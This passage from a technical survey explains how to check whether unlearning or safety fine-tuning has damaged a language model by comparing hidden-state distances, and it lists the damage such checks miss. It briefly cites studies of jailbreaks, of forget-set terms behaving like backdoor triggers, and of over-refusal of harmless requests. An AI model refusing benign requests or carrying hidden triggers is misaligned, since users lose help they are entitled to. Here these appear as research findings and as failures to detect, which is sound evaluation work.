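with $\lambda_j$ as the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. Training minimises the loss, and this loss gets smaller as the first $k$ directions gain a larger share of the variance. The formula therefore rewards concentration, and the accompanying text also says that the term encourages it. If the experiments used this formula, false refusals fell under pressure towards more concentration, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in the abstract. A developer should measure refusals directly and not infer them from how concentrated the variance is.

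### Concepts and layers under preference training

Saha and colleagues compared models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. They used four such pairs and a benchmark of 20,439 prompts labelled by concept and by whether they are safe. Their basic quantity starts with the direction $v_\ell$ in which the hidden state at layer $\ell$ would have to move to make the first token of the reference answer more likely. The turning between two layers is the angle

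$$\omega_\ell=\arccos\frac{v_\ell\cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert\,\lVert v_{\ell+1}\rVert}.$$

Their main measure, a form of torsion, measures a similar kind of turning, based on how a prompt's hidden states vary together in adjacent layers. Neither quantity involves comparing prompts. If preference training rotated all the hidden states at a single layer in the same way, every distance matrix would stay the same, but the turning into and out of that layer would generally change.

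Torsion changed more for normative concepts such as justice (an average of 1.74 on the study's scale) than for factual ones (1.47), a difference of about 18%. War changed most, even though the benchmark labels it as factual. The largest changes were at layers 29–30 in OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, layer 20 in Llama-3.1 and layer 14 in Mistral. The layer given for Llama-3.1 is unreliable, because its peak varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 13 layers.

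Scores changed more for safe prompts than for unsafe ones in all four pairs. In OLMo-2, the average change was 0.0059 for safe prompts and 0.0042 for unsafe ones, from a starting level of nearly 1. These changes are consistent but tiny, and Saha and colleagues do not test whether they affect behaviour. Still, the result is a reason to include harmless questions about ethics and politics in the probe set, since preference training may affect them more than questions about recipes. CKA varied little between concepts in the same study, so a single CKA score could miss such differences.

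*GRAFT* (2026) reports the same peak layers on the same benchmark and also finds larger changes for safe prompts. Several of its headline statistics are identical to those of Saha and colleagues, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It reports that torsion was 20 to 46 times larger for normative concepts than for factual ones, rather than 18% larger. Part of this gap may arise because *GRAFT* emphasizes a different measure, which describes how unevenly the turning is spread over directions. Until someone reconciles the two results, the size of the difference between concepts is too uncertain to use in setting thresholds.

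*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured same-input drift, or how far training moved the last token's hidden state, for benign instructions and for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). When the training taught refusals, LoRA moved the hidden states of benign inputs less than full fine-tuning did, and those of jailbreaks more. Preference training moved hidden states less than refusal training. These results differ from the torsion results on which prompts change most, but the two are compatible because a hidden state can move a long way without any change in turning between layers. The drift results suggest that the training method affects how much of the change reaches benign inputs.

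### Splitting the matrix into blocks

A developer can add harmful prompts to the probe set and divide the distance matrix into three blocks to separate intended changes from possible damage. With 300 benign and 100 harmful prompts, the blocks contain 44,850 benign-benign pairs, 30,000 benign-harmful pairs and 4,950 harmful-harmful pairs.

A single score for the whole matrix can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that squared distances in the base model average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that harmful prompts are mixed in among benign ones. Safety fine-tuning then moves every harmful prompt by the same vector, of length 1, in a new direction. Every benign-harmful squared distance grows by 1, and the others stay the same. In a second case, both models already separate the two groups by this much, but the edit replaces the distances among benign prompts with unrelated ones that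 have the same average and spread. Pearson RSA on the squared distances would be roughly:

| Case | Whole matrix | Benign-benign block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts move away and benign prompts stay put | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| The separation stays and the benign pattern is lost | 0.92 | 0 |

The whole-matrix score would raise an alarm over the successful edit and make the destructive one look fairly safe. Each block needs its own expectation:

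| Block | What to expect | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign-benign | About as much change as in harmless control edits | More change than in the controls, especially in the near band |
| Benign-harmful | A larger average distance, unless the base model already separated the groups well | No increase where one was intended, or benign prompts moving towards harmful ones |
| Harmful-harmful | Possibly large changes, as different requests come to receive similar refusals | Loss of distinctions that the model needs for a safe answer |

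The distances between pairs of benign prompts' hidden states are the main test for collateral damage. If the developer uses centred cosine distance, the centre should be the average of the benign prompts' hidden states alone. Otherwise, the intended movement of the harmful prompts' hidden states would affect these distances too.

The distances between benign prompts may also show signs of excessive refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that a single direction captured refusals of harmful requests across tasks. The directions associated with refusing safe requests varied by task and lay within the clusters of hidden states for benign tasks. Scoring translation, summarising and other common tasks separately could therefore reveal changes that an average over all benign prompts would hide.

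The average distance in the benign-harmful block can grow even when a few benign prompts move closer to harmful ones. For each benign prompt, the developer can count the harmful prompts among its nearest neighbours in each model. If the exam question gains several harmful neighbours, the developer has reason to check whether the modified model now refuses to answer it. A model can also start refusing a request without any change in these distances.

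The harmful-harmful block is the hardest to judge. If the model now gives the same refusal to every harmful request, the hidden states for those requests may move closer together in the layers near the output. That could be acceptable for two requests about explosives, but not for a request about poisoning someone and a message from a person considering suicide, because the person considering suicide needs a different kind of answer.

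*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) offers a partial precedent from fine-tuning on reasoning data. It computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models separately for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then took the ratio

$$r=\frac{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

In a model with 3 billion parameters, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, so the structure had changed more for harmful prompts there. In layers 12 to 16, it was slightly below 1. Some early layers also had ratios above 2, but $1-\text{CKA}$ was less than 0.035 there, and the paper treats those ratios as noise. A developer should therefore report both CKA values and not just the ratio, because the ratio would stay the same if the change in both groups doubled. Computing CKA on each group separately also leaves out comparisons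 between benign and harmful prompts.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the result can depend on when the developer reads the hidden state. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts at the last token before the reasoning and at the last token before the final answer. In all the original models it tested, the two groups were only weakly separated at the first point and much more clearly at the second. A developer who reads only the end of the prompt could wrongly conclude that safety training had failed to separate them. But if each model writes its own reasoning, the two models will have processed different text before answering. The developer can keep the comparison fair by giving both models the base model's reasoning.

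## Damage the comparison does not detect

A modified model can pass the distance check at every layer and still be damaged. When Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compare hidden states in *Erased, but Not Gone*, they sensibly treat a score outside the range of normal variation as evidence of a problem, without taking a score within that range as evidence that there is none.

Researchers have shown in experiments that the comparison misses some kinds of damage. Other kinds are inferred from how the scores work or how models produce text, and nobody appears to have tested them after unlearning or safety fine-tuning. These inferences are labeled below.

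### Intact hidden states and wrong answers

The last stage of a network turns the final hidden state into an output. In an image classifier, this stage gives every class a score. In a language model, it gives every possible next token a score. If $h(x)$ is the final hidden state for input $x$ and $g$ is the last stage, the output is

$$f(x)=g(h(x)).$$

An edit that changes only $g$ leaves every hidden state unchanged. The two distance matrices are then identical and RSA is 1, however much the model's answers change.

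Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, demonstrated this in classifiers. They found that many unlearning methods succeed mainly because the last-layer features and the final classifier no longer fit each other. The features still separated the classes well, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, recovered nearly the original accuracy. Changing only the final classifier was enough to make accuracy on the forgotten data negligible while maintaining accuracy on the rest. Their theoretical argument assumes neural collapse, a pattern in well-trained classifiers where the features of each class cluster tightly around their average.

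The researchers in those experiments intended the loss of accuracy. Nothing in the mechanism restricts it to intended losses, so an edit could presumably cut off benign knowledge in the same way. This is an inference, and so is extending the result from classifiers to language models. Xu and colleagues found high CKA alongside collapsed accuracy in language models, which fits the pattern, but they did not isolate the output stage as the cause.

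A theorem in *Erased, but Not Gone* states that an unlearned classifier can give the same output as a retrained one for every input in the dataset, even though its hidden states have a different distribution on the forget set, the retain set or both. This is easy to misread as proof of the blind spot, which is the reverse case: equal hidden states with different outputs. The argument above proves the blind spot by keeping $h$ and replacing $g$. The theorem also doesn't imply that the distances differ. If we rotate all the hidden states and adjust $g$ to undo the rotation, the hidden states change but the outputs and distances stay the same.

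The experiments in the same paper are more relevant. Yong and colleagues made classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and compared their hidden states with those of ten retrained classifiers. Here are the results on the retain set for three unlearning methods:

| Method | Retain accuracy | Average CKA with retrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 99.0% | 0.819 |
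| Amnesiac | 97.9% | 0.786 |
| Boundary Shrink | 84.3% | 0.750 |

Boundary Shrink lost about 14 percentage points more accuracy than Amnesiac, but its CKA was only 0.036 lower. SCRUB and Amnesiac differed by almost as much in CKA (0.033), but by only one point in accuracy. Similar CKA scores can therefore go with very different amounts of damage. These scores come from comparisons with retrained classifiers instead of the original, so this isn't quite the check described here.

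A developer can check for this kind of damage by comparing the two models' answers and next-token probabilities on the same probe set. This takes no extra runs because both models compute these probabilities anyway. If the answers have got worse but the distances don't reveal any damage, a linear probe can help explain why. Training a new probe on the modified model tests whether the information is still there. The developer can then apply a probe trained on the base model, without retraining it, to test whether the information is still where the original output stage would read it.

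### Rotated and rescaled hidden states

The same problem can arise in the middle of a network. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change RSA or CKA scores, but each layer has learned to use particular directions. If the next layer computes $Wh$ from a hidden state $h$, and an edit rotates every hidden state by $R$ without changing $W$, the layer now computes $WRh$. In the earlier example of four prompts, flipping the rectangle left to right would put the cooking questions where the next layer was trained to receive chemistry questions, without changing any of the six distances.

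Rescaling the hidden states changes how much the later layers' additions count. Suppose an edit makes every hidden state at layer 10 ten times as long. Layer 11 normalises its input, so it still adds a vector of the usual size, but relative to the hidden state that vector is now a tenth as large as before. The same is true of the layers above, at least at first. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap between the original and edited models at layer 10 are still all exactly 1.

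These two effects are mathematically certain, but no published study seems to have found an unlearning or safety edit that produces either in pure form. A short training run is unlikely to cause a complete rotation, but a partial one that turns a few directions a later layer depends on is more plausible.

Other measurements can reveal both effects. The ratio of average distances would be 10 in the rescaling example, and same-input drift would be large after a substantial rotation. If later layers process their inputs incorrectly as a result, the arrangement of their own hidden states will probably change too, which is another reason to check many layers. The risk of missing damage is greatest at the last layer because no hidden states follow it, so a developer has to rely on drift and the model's outputs there.

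### Features that take up little of the distance

A feature here is a property of the input that the model has computed, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Some features shift the hidden states a lot and others hardly at all, and the size of the shift can have little to do with how much the model's answers depend on the feature.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated this with small networks that received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks reported both perfectly on new data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the hidden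 states just before the output, and the hard one about 5%.

We can work out what this would do to the check. Suppose that the features lie along separate, uncorrelated directions, and let $\lambda_i$ be the share of the variance along direction $i$. If an edit erases feature $r$ completely and changes nothing else, then

$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_r^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Take an easy feature with 50% of the variance, a hard one with 5%, and spread the remaining 45% evenly over 50 other directions:

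| Feature erased | Linear CKA | Pearson RSA on squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (50% of the variance) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Hard (5% of the variance) | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The modified model could no longer answer any question that depended on the hard feature, yet both scores would be 0.995.

The original experiments gave a similar result for whole networks. By RSA, a network that computed both features was very similar to one that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could be less similar to one another on this measure than to networks that computed only easy features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results. These networks were trained separately, so the experiments do not show what happens when someone edits one network. They show that a network with the hard ability and a network without it can have very similar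 distance matrices.

Networks represented features more weakly if they were harder to compute, learned later or rarer in the training data. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easy feature but did not close it. The pattern also appeared in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. When they were trained on English sentences generated from a set of grammar rules, the identity of a noun accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. An exception was a common type of image network, which in one experiment represented shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn.

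If the same holds in large language models, rare and difficult knowledge would tend to contribute little to the distance between prompts. This is an inference, but it is worrying because ordinary benchmarks are also least likely to cover rare knowledge.

The developer can make the comparison more sensitive by scoring groups of similar inputs separately. In the example above, if the developer compares only inputs with the same value of the easy feature, that feature adds nothing to their distances, and erasing the hard one lowers RSA to about 0.87. Neighbour overlap with a small $k$ should also fall, since each input's nearest neighbours mostly come from its own group.

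Reducing the hidden states to a few principal directions before comparing them would make the problem worse. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature took at least four directions. If the developer knows which property matters, a linear probe for that property is a more direct test than any distance.

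### Small angles and large changes in features

Chopra's measurements suggest another way for a small movement to matter. In addition to the safety run, Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school maths and calls to software tools. In all four runs, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and its earlier version stayed at 0.96 or above. The similarity between their sparse features, from a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features, was much lower:

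| Training data, layer 22 | Hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

These numbers measure same-input drift, not changes in the distances between inputs.

A cosine near 1 still leaves room for a sizeable movement. If a hidden state keeps its length and has cosine similarity $c$ with its old version, it has moved by

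$$\lVert\delta\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}\;\lVert h\rVert,$$

which is 0.20 of its length for $c=0.98$ and 0.28 for $c=0.96$. Whether that is a lot depends on how close together the prompts were. Two different prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are also 0.20 apart, so either could move as far as the distance between them. If they moved in unrelated directions, they would end up about 1.7 times as far apart as before. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.8, the same movements would increase the distance by less than a tenth.

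The sparse features can change more than the hidden states because each feature switches off completely below a threshold. Suppose a hidden state has length 1 and a feature is active when the component along its direction exceeds 0.10. If the component is 0.11, moving the hidden state by 0.02 in the opposite direction turns the feature off, and a cosine of 0.98 allows ten times that movement.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning switched features unrelated to the task. At layer 22, code-related features made up 40% of the switched features after training on logical inference and 25% after training on school maths, although neither task involves code. These percentages come from small counts, because the method lists only the ten most frequently switched features for each unusual direction of change, so 40% means four features out of ten. The share of switched features labelled as unrelated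 also depended on the autoencoder. For the safety run at layer 22, it fell from 40% with 16,384 features to 10% with 262,144.

The same method also casts doubt on Chopra's claim that safety training is unusual because it disturbs early layers most. Chopra reports 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method lists ten features per direction, so these totals only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

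None of this shows that the model lost an ability, because the study did not test for one. The study showed that sparse features can change a great deal while the angles stay small, but only in one model with 1 billion parameters. It is an inference that the distance check would miss any resulting damage. If a suitable autoencoder exists for the base model, a developer can run the probe set through it and look for features that used to respond to a topic and no longer do. The developer should do the same with the harmless control edit, since any training may make the autoencoder's features fit less well.

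### One word from the forget set

In language models, the best-documented damage that the comparison can miss is failure on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. The model answers a question correctly without the word but fails when the word is included. If the probe set has only questions without such words, its distance matrices won't show the failure.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, using the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They made Zephyr-7B and two other models forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Then they replaced one random wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set, leaving the question and correct answer unchanged.

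For Zephyr, the changed option cut accuracy relative to the base model by 19% after RMU and by 51% after NPO with a penalty on the retain set. The same NPO model scored at most 2.1 percentage points below the base model on each of eight other benchmarks, so it would have appeared nearly undamaged in most evaluations.

Dang and colleagues compare the mechanism to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. Unlearning repeatedly pairs terms in the forget set with meaningless hidden states or suppressed answers, so the model can end up linking the terms themselves to that response, even in a question about something else. In their mathematical analysis, a term from the forget set adds a small random vector $\epsilon$ to the hidden state. This changes the output by about $J\epsilon$, where $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to the hidden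 state. A larger $\epsilon$ should then cause more errors, and in their experiments, accuracy on the changed questions did tend to fall as they increased the length of RMU's random target.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, repeated the test. One of their changed questions asks what a keloid is, and the options are evidence of infection, a firm mass of scar tissue, a fine scar and SARS-CoV-2. They also added two other tests. In one, a question about hazardous biology or cybersecurity, with its answer, comes before an ordinary MMLU question. In the other, a short label such as "biosecurity risk" comes before a question on an unrelated subject such as accounting. They ran these on Zephyr-7B after RMU, after RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training on hidden states, and after their own method, RA²:

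| Accuracy on | Base model | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MMLU | 58.1% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| MMLU with one wrong option changed | 61.1% | 52.6% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| MMLU after a hazardous question | 55.9% | 29.5% | 24.5% | 42.2% |
| MMLU questions after a risk label | 53.1% | 50.2% | 42.3% | 56.7% |

RMU-LAT had the best ordinary MMLU score of the three methods and the worst score on every other test. After a hazardous question, it did no better than guessing. The base model did slightly better with the changed option than without it, probably because an option like SARS-CoV-2 is easy to rule out. The right baseline for a modified model is therefore the base model's score on the same changed questions. Against that baseline RMU lost 8.5 points, compared with 3.9 against its own ordinary score.

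The model can fail completely after RMU. In one example, it correctly said that chlorophyll makes plants green, but when a note about a biosecurity review came before the same question, its answer began "This is a saaaa".

RA² works by pulling the hidden states of forget text towards nearby hidden states from the retain set, while RMU pulls them towards a random target. To test whether the direction matters, Ling and colleagues rotated RA²'s target in 30-degree steps from directly towards the retain set to directly away from it. Across the twelve resulting models, accuracy on the dangerous questions stayed between 27% and 31%, so the forgetting was about equally strong, and accuracy on ordinary MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%. But accuracy with the changed option ranged from 57.2%, which indicates little damage, when the hidden states moved towards the retain set to 23.9%, no better than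 chance, in one of the directions pointing away from it.

The behavioural failure is well demonstrated. Neither study computed the distances between ordinary prompts, so it remains an inference that those distances would look normal. The inference is probably correct for RMU and RA², since both penalise movement of the retain set's hidden states.

The comparison misses this damage because of the choice of inputs, not the score, so adding probes can fix the problem. For each of, say, 50 harmless prompts, the developer can add two versions to the probe set, one with a term from the forget set and one with an unfamiliar term from another field. If the edit has turned the forget term into a trigger, the distance between the two versions should change much more than it does in the control edits. The developer should also score the versions with the forget term as a separate group, because the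 edit may have erased the differences between them.

Ling and colleagues used a similar pairing to compare outputs. Let $D(q)$ be the distance between the scores that the base and modified models give to the four answer options for prompt $q$, after subtracting each model's average score. If $q^-$ has the risk label and $q^+$ has a harmless label such as "general biology", their measure is the average of

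$$D(q^-)-D(q^+).$$

The measure was 1.44 for RMU, 2.54 for RMU-LAT and 0.60 for RA². It has to be read together with accuracy, because a method that ruins the model's answers under both labels can also get a small value. Gradient ascent, for example, scored 0.07 for this reason, and its accuracy after the risk label was 21%.

### Refusals from a shared shift

Safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests without changing how those requests relate to one another. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a language model gives token $t$ the score $w_t\cdot h$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. If an edit adds the same vector $m$ to the last hidden state of every prompt, the score becomes

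$$w_t\cdot(h+m)=w_t\cdot h+w_t\cdot m.$$

Every prompt gets the same bonus for token $t$, and no distance changes.

Suppose the first word of a refusal originally had a logit 4 below that of the first word of a helpful answer. If the model chose only between these two words, it would refuse about 2% of the time. If the shared shift raises the refusal word's logit by 5 relative to the answer word's, the model would refuse about 73% of the time, but RSA on Euclidean or centred cosine distances would still be exactly 1.

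A shift can stay hidden even if it differs between prompts. Suppose typical distances between hidden states are about 100, and the edit moves half the benign prompts by 5 in a new direction. The distance between a moved prompt and an unmoved one grows from 100 to about 100.1.

Benign refusals could rise while the distances stay the same, but this is an inference, because no published study seems to have measured such a case. Liu and colleagues found more refusals in models with more safety data, but their measure of structure changed as well. The two did not always move together. The cosine similarity of the direction they tracked was lower with 80% safety data (0.77) than with 50% (0.82), but the model refused slightly fewer benign prompts (85% against 86%). The opposite change, a loss of refusals, provides some indirect evidence. The uncensored DarkIdol model that Messenger scanned complied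 with almost every harmful request, even though its hidden states still separated harmful prompts from benign ones.

The simplest test is to count refusals. A developer can give both models a few hundred harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, along with ordinary requests from each band, and read the ones that only the modified model refuses. The movement of the average hidden state can give an early warning. Measuring this movement along the direction that separates refused requests from answered ones in the base model is more informative, because a movement of 5 may look negligible next to the full length of a hidden state.

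### Single facts

An edit may also change one fact without changing related facts. With 500 inputs, each prompt affects only 0.4% of the pairwise distances. Even if those distances became random, RSA would fall only to about 0.996. The score for that input would show the change, but only if the probe set included a question about that fact.

Often the distances between hidden states would hardly change even though the model's answer became wrong. Suppose a model asked for Einstein's birthplace gives Ulm a probability of 60% and Munich 30%. Their logits differ by $\ln 2\approx0.7$, so a small movement of the hidden state towards Munich is enough to reverse the answer. The hidden state would still represent a question about Einstein's birthplace, and its nearest neighbours would probably be the same.

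This could happen in a language model without visibly changing the distances, but that is an inference. The small networks with an easy and a hard feature offer some support for it. Lampinen and colleagues moved hidden states along the direction for one feature and checked whether the network's answer changed. They could reverse its answers about the hard feature with much smaller movements than the easy feature required, and these smaller movements didn't change its answers about the easy feature.

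The developer can test individual facts by asking questions with known answers in several wordings. Average accuracy may miss the damage, because it stays the same if the model starts getting 50 questions wrong and 50 others right. The developer can learn more by listing the answers that changed and comparing that list with the one for a control edit. Recording the probability of the correct answer also helps, because it can fall a long way before the answer changes.

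### Errors that build up in long answers

The check usually compares hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. These states mainly affect the first token of the answer, so the check can miss errors that appear much later in a long answer. Each error also becomes part of the text the model continues from.

Some simple arithmetic shows how a tiny change could grow. Suppose that the base model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tokens and the modified model once in 1,000, independently at each token:

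| Length of answer | Base model, share with a mistake | Modified model, share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1% | 1% |
| 500 tokens | 5% | 39% |
| 2,000 tokens | 18% | 86% |

The two models would score almost the same on a test with one-word answers. In practice, one error often leads to another, which could make the difference larger still.

No study discussed here measures this effect after unlearning, so it is also an inference. One example from Ling and colleagues at least shows an answer that starts well and then deteriorates. Their prompt gave a note about biosecurity and then asked which blood cells carry oxygen. The model edited with RA² correctly named red blood cells, but went on to write "containtain" and "proteintein".

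To check whether errors build up over a long answer, a developer can have both models write long answers to the same prompts and have graders judge them without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts should include tasks where an early mistake makes the later steps wrong, such as a multi-step calculation or a program. The developer can also run both models over the same long text and compare their hidden states and next-token probabilities at later positions. This keeps the distance matrices comparable, but it won't show errors building up, because both models continue from correct text at every step.

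### Subjects missing from the probe set

Damage to a subject cannot affect the distances if no probe draws on that subject. This needs no experiment to establish, but we can estimate how large the gap is likely to be. Suppose that an edit damages the knowledge behind a share $q$ of the requests people actually send. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen requests include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

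If the share $q$ of requests that concern the damaged subject is 0.2%, a random sample of 500 requests has a 37% chance of including none of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs about $3/q$ requests, or 1,500. Reliable detection takes more, because a single affected request would be easy to overlook.

A random sample of real requests, with personal information removed, is still a good complement to a probe set designed by a developer, because it can include subjects nobody thought of. The designed set is better for subjects that are rare but important, such as first aid for poisoning. Chopra's results on switched features are weak evidence about any particular subject, but they are a reason to include some code even after an edit unrelated to programming.

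### Supplementary tests

| Damage | Evidence | Expected effect on the distances | Supplementary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output stage misreads intact hidden states | Demonstrated in classifiers, inferred for benign knowledge in language models | None if only the output stage changed | Answers, next-token probabilities and linear probes |
| All hidden states rotate or change in length | Mathematically certain, but no known case from these edits | None in the scores at that layer, possibly some in later layers | Same-input drift, ratio of average distances and outputs |
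| Loss of a low-variance feature | Demonstrated in small networks, inferred for edited language models | Very small in a global score, larger within groups of similar inputs | Linear probes for known properties, and scores within groups |
| Many sparse features change within a small angle | Demonstrated in one small language model, without a test for lost abilities | Unknown, from none to large among close neighbours | Sparse features in the edited model and a control |
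| A forget-set word triggers failure | Demonstrated in language models, though without measuring distances | Probably little among ordinary prompts, more between matched versions | Matched prompts with and without the word |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Demonstrated alongside structural change, inferred without it | None if all prompts shift together | Refusal counts on harmless prompts |
| A single changed fact | Inferred | At most 0.4% of the distances with 500 inputs | Questions with known answers, compared one by one |
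| Errors that build up in long answers | Inferred | Little or none at the end of the prompt | Long answers graded without knowing which model wrote them |
| Damage to a subject missing from the probe set | Certain by construction | None | A second probe set drawn from real requests |

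## Responding to a failed check

A score below its limit doesn't show whether the model lost anything, or what it lost. Before changing the edit, the developer has to find which inputs and layers lowered the score and test the model's answers on the subjects those inputs cover.

### Finding the inputs

Every input has its own row in the distance matrix, so it can have its own score. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, compute one from inner products. If $K_i$ lists the centred inner products between input $i$ and all the inputs in the base model, and $K'_i$ is the same list in the modified model, then

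$$\text{score}_i=\cos(K_i,K'_i).$$

In the earlier example where prompt d collapsed onto prompt c, d has the lowest score, 0.80. The other three prompts score between 0.92 and 0.94.

Kolling and colleagues tried this on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Overall similarity was high, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test pictures scored below 0.85, and the classifiers disagreed most about the low-scoring pictures. They also examined word vectors that other researchers had altered to remove gender stereotypes. The words that changed most were those like "waitress", whose gender is part of their meaning and which the researchers had meant to preserve.

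A low score for one prompt is weak evidence of damage. With five control edits, an unaffected prompt will score below all five about one time in six, so about 83 of 500 unaffected prompts will do so by chance. Low scores are stronger evidence if many of the low-scoring prompts share a subject.

To find such groups without sorting the prompts by hand, a developer can adapt a method from Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, who tested it on image models. They replace each distance with a rank, so that $r_{ij}=1$ means $j$ is the nearest neighbour of $i$. With $r$ for the base model and $r'$ for the modified one, the change for a pair is

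$$G_{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_{ij}-r'_{ij}}{\min(r_{ij},r'_{ij})}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the value levels off. With $\gamma=1$, a neighbour that drops from rank 1 to rank 101 gets −1.00, while one that drops from 500 to 600 gets only −0.20. Clustering the pairs with strongly negative values gives groups of prompts that the base model kept together and the modified model has pulled apart. Exchanging the two models gives groups that the edit has pushed together, which are the ones to read first if the concern is lost distinctions.

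### Finding the layers

Each layer builds on the one below, so a change at layer 7 will usually lower the scores of many layers above it. The developer can therefore start with the lowest layer whose score falls below its limit. To find out which layer causes the wrong answers, the developer can copy the base model's weights back into one edited layer at a time and ask the failed questions again.

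*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes such a test. A language model diagnosed a damaged copy, named one weight matrix as the cause, and proposed changes to that matrix and 19 others. Applying only the change to the named matrix brought accuracy on 200 held-out problems close to the base model's, while applying only the other 19 changes left the copy broken.

After unlearning, restoring a layer may also bring back the forgotten knowledge, so the developer has to repeat the forget-set test each time. If the original distances and the forgotten knowledge return together, the same weights probably carry both, and restoring that layer won't be enough to repair the damage without undoing the unlearning.

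### Testing the flagged subjects

The next step is to write new questions on the flagged subjects and give them to the base model, the modified model and the control models. The questions should be new because chance partly determined which prompts were flagged. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so detecting a loss of 2 or 3 points requires many more questions. If the modified model answers as well as the base model, the developer should still run the supplementary tests for refusals and long answers before treating the change in structure as harmless.

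### Gentler edits, broader retain sets and repairs

If the damage is real, the simplest remedy is a weaker edit, with a lower learning rate, fewer steps or more weight on the retain set. Ling and colleagues varied these strengths for their unlearning method, RA², whose retain term has the same form as RMU's. In the base model, accuracy is 63.7% on dangerous biology, 58.1% on MMLU and 55.9% on MMLU questions that follow a hazardous one:

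| Version of RA² | Dangerous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, retain weight 260 | 29.3% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Retain weight 80 | 27.3% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| Retain weight 0 | 24.0% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| Much weaker pull on forget inputs | 62.7% | 58.3% | 54.4% |
| Edit to a single layer | 63.2% | 58.4% | 55.7% |

Raising the retain weight from 80 to 260 improved scores by only 1.3 points on ordinary MMLU but by 13.7 points near the forgotten subject, and it barely reduced forgetting. The two weakest edits did little damage because they caused almost no forgetting. A developer who weakens an edit therefore has to remeasure both forgetting and damage.

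A broader retain set is a better choice when the damage is concentrated in one subject. *What Should LLMs Forget* uses the same idea during training by sampling retain examples more often if they are close to the forget set. If vaccine knowledge is damaged, broadening the retain set would mean adding ordinary texts on vaccines and immunity. Someone who knows the field should check that these texts don't teach the dangerous material again. The texts must also be kept out of the probe set.

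Another option is to repair the model after the edit. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each and compared ways to undo the side effects. Moving the weights part of the way back to the base model recovered 76.3% of the lost accuracy on other benchmarks and kept 97.5% of the accuracy on the new task. Their method uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix of weight changes into directions, then discards those with small singular values (for a square matrix, below about 2.86 times the median). This recovered 80.9% and kept 97.3%. *HyperRepair* (2026) generates a small add-on network from a model's hidden states, which brought fine-tuned models to 93.4% of their base models' general score while keeping 99.5% of their score in the new domain.

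All these results come from ordinary fine-tuning. After unlearning, moving the weights back toward the base model also moves them back toward the forgotten knowledge. Discarding weak directions may not help, because damage to a neighbouring subject could lie in the same strong directions as the forgetting. Discarding them would also leave a LoRA update unchanged, because its median singular value is zero.

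### Holding positions or preserving distances

A third option is to add a loss that preserves the pairwise structure during the edit. RMU's retain term already does this indirectly. If inputs $i$ and $j$ move by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|d'_{ij}-d_{ij}\big|\le\lVert\delta_i\rVert+\lVert\delta_j\rVert,$$

so retain inputs that stay in place also keep their distances. The reverse isn't true. In the earlier example of four prompts, RMU's penalty would average 9 for mirroring, which changes no distance, but only 4.5 for the swap, which changes four of the six.

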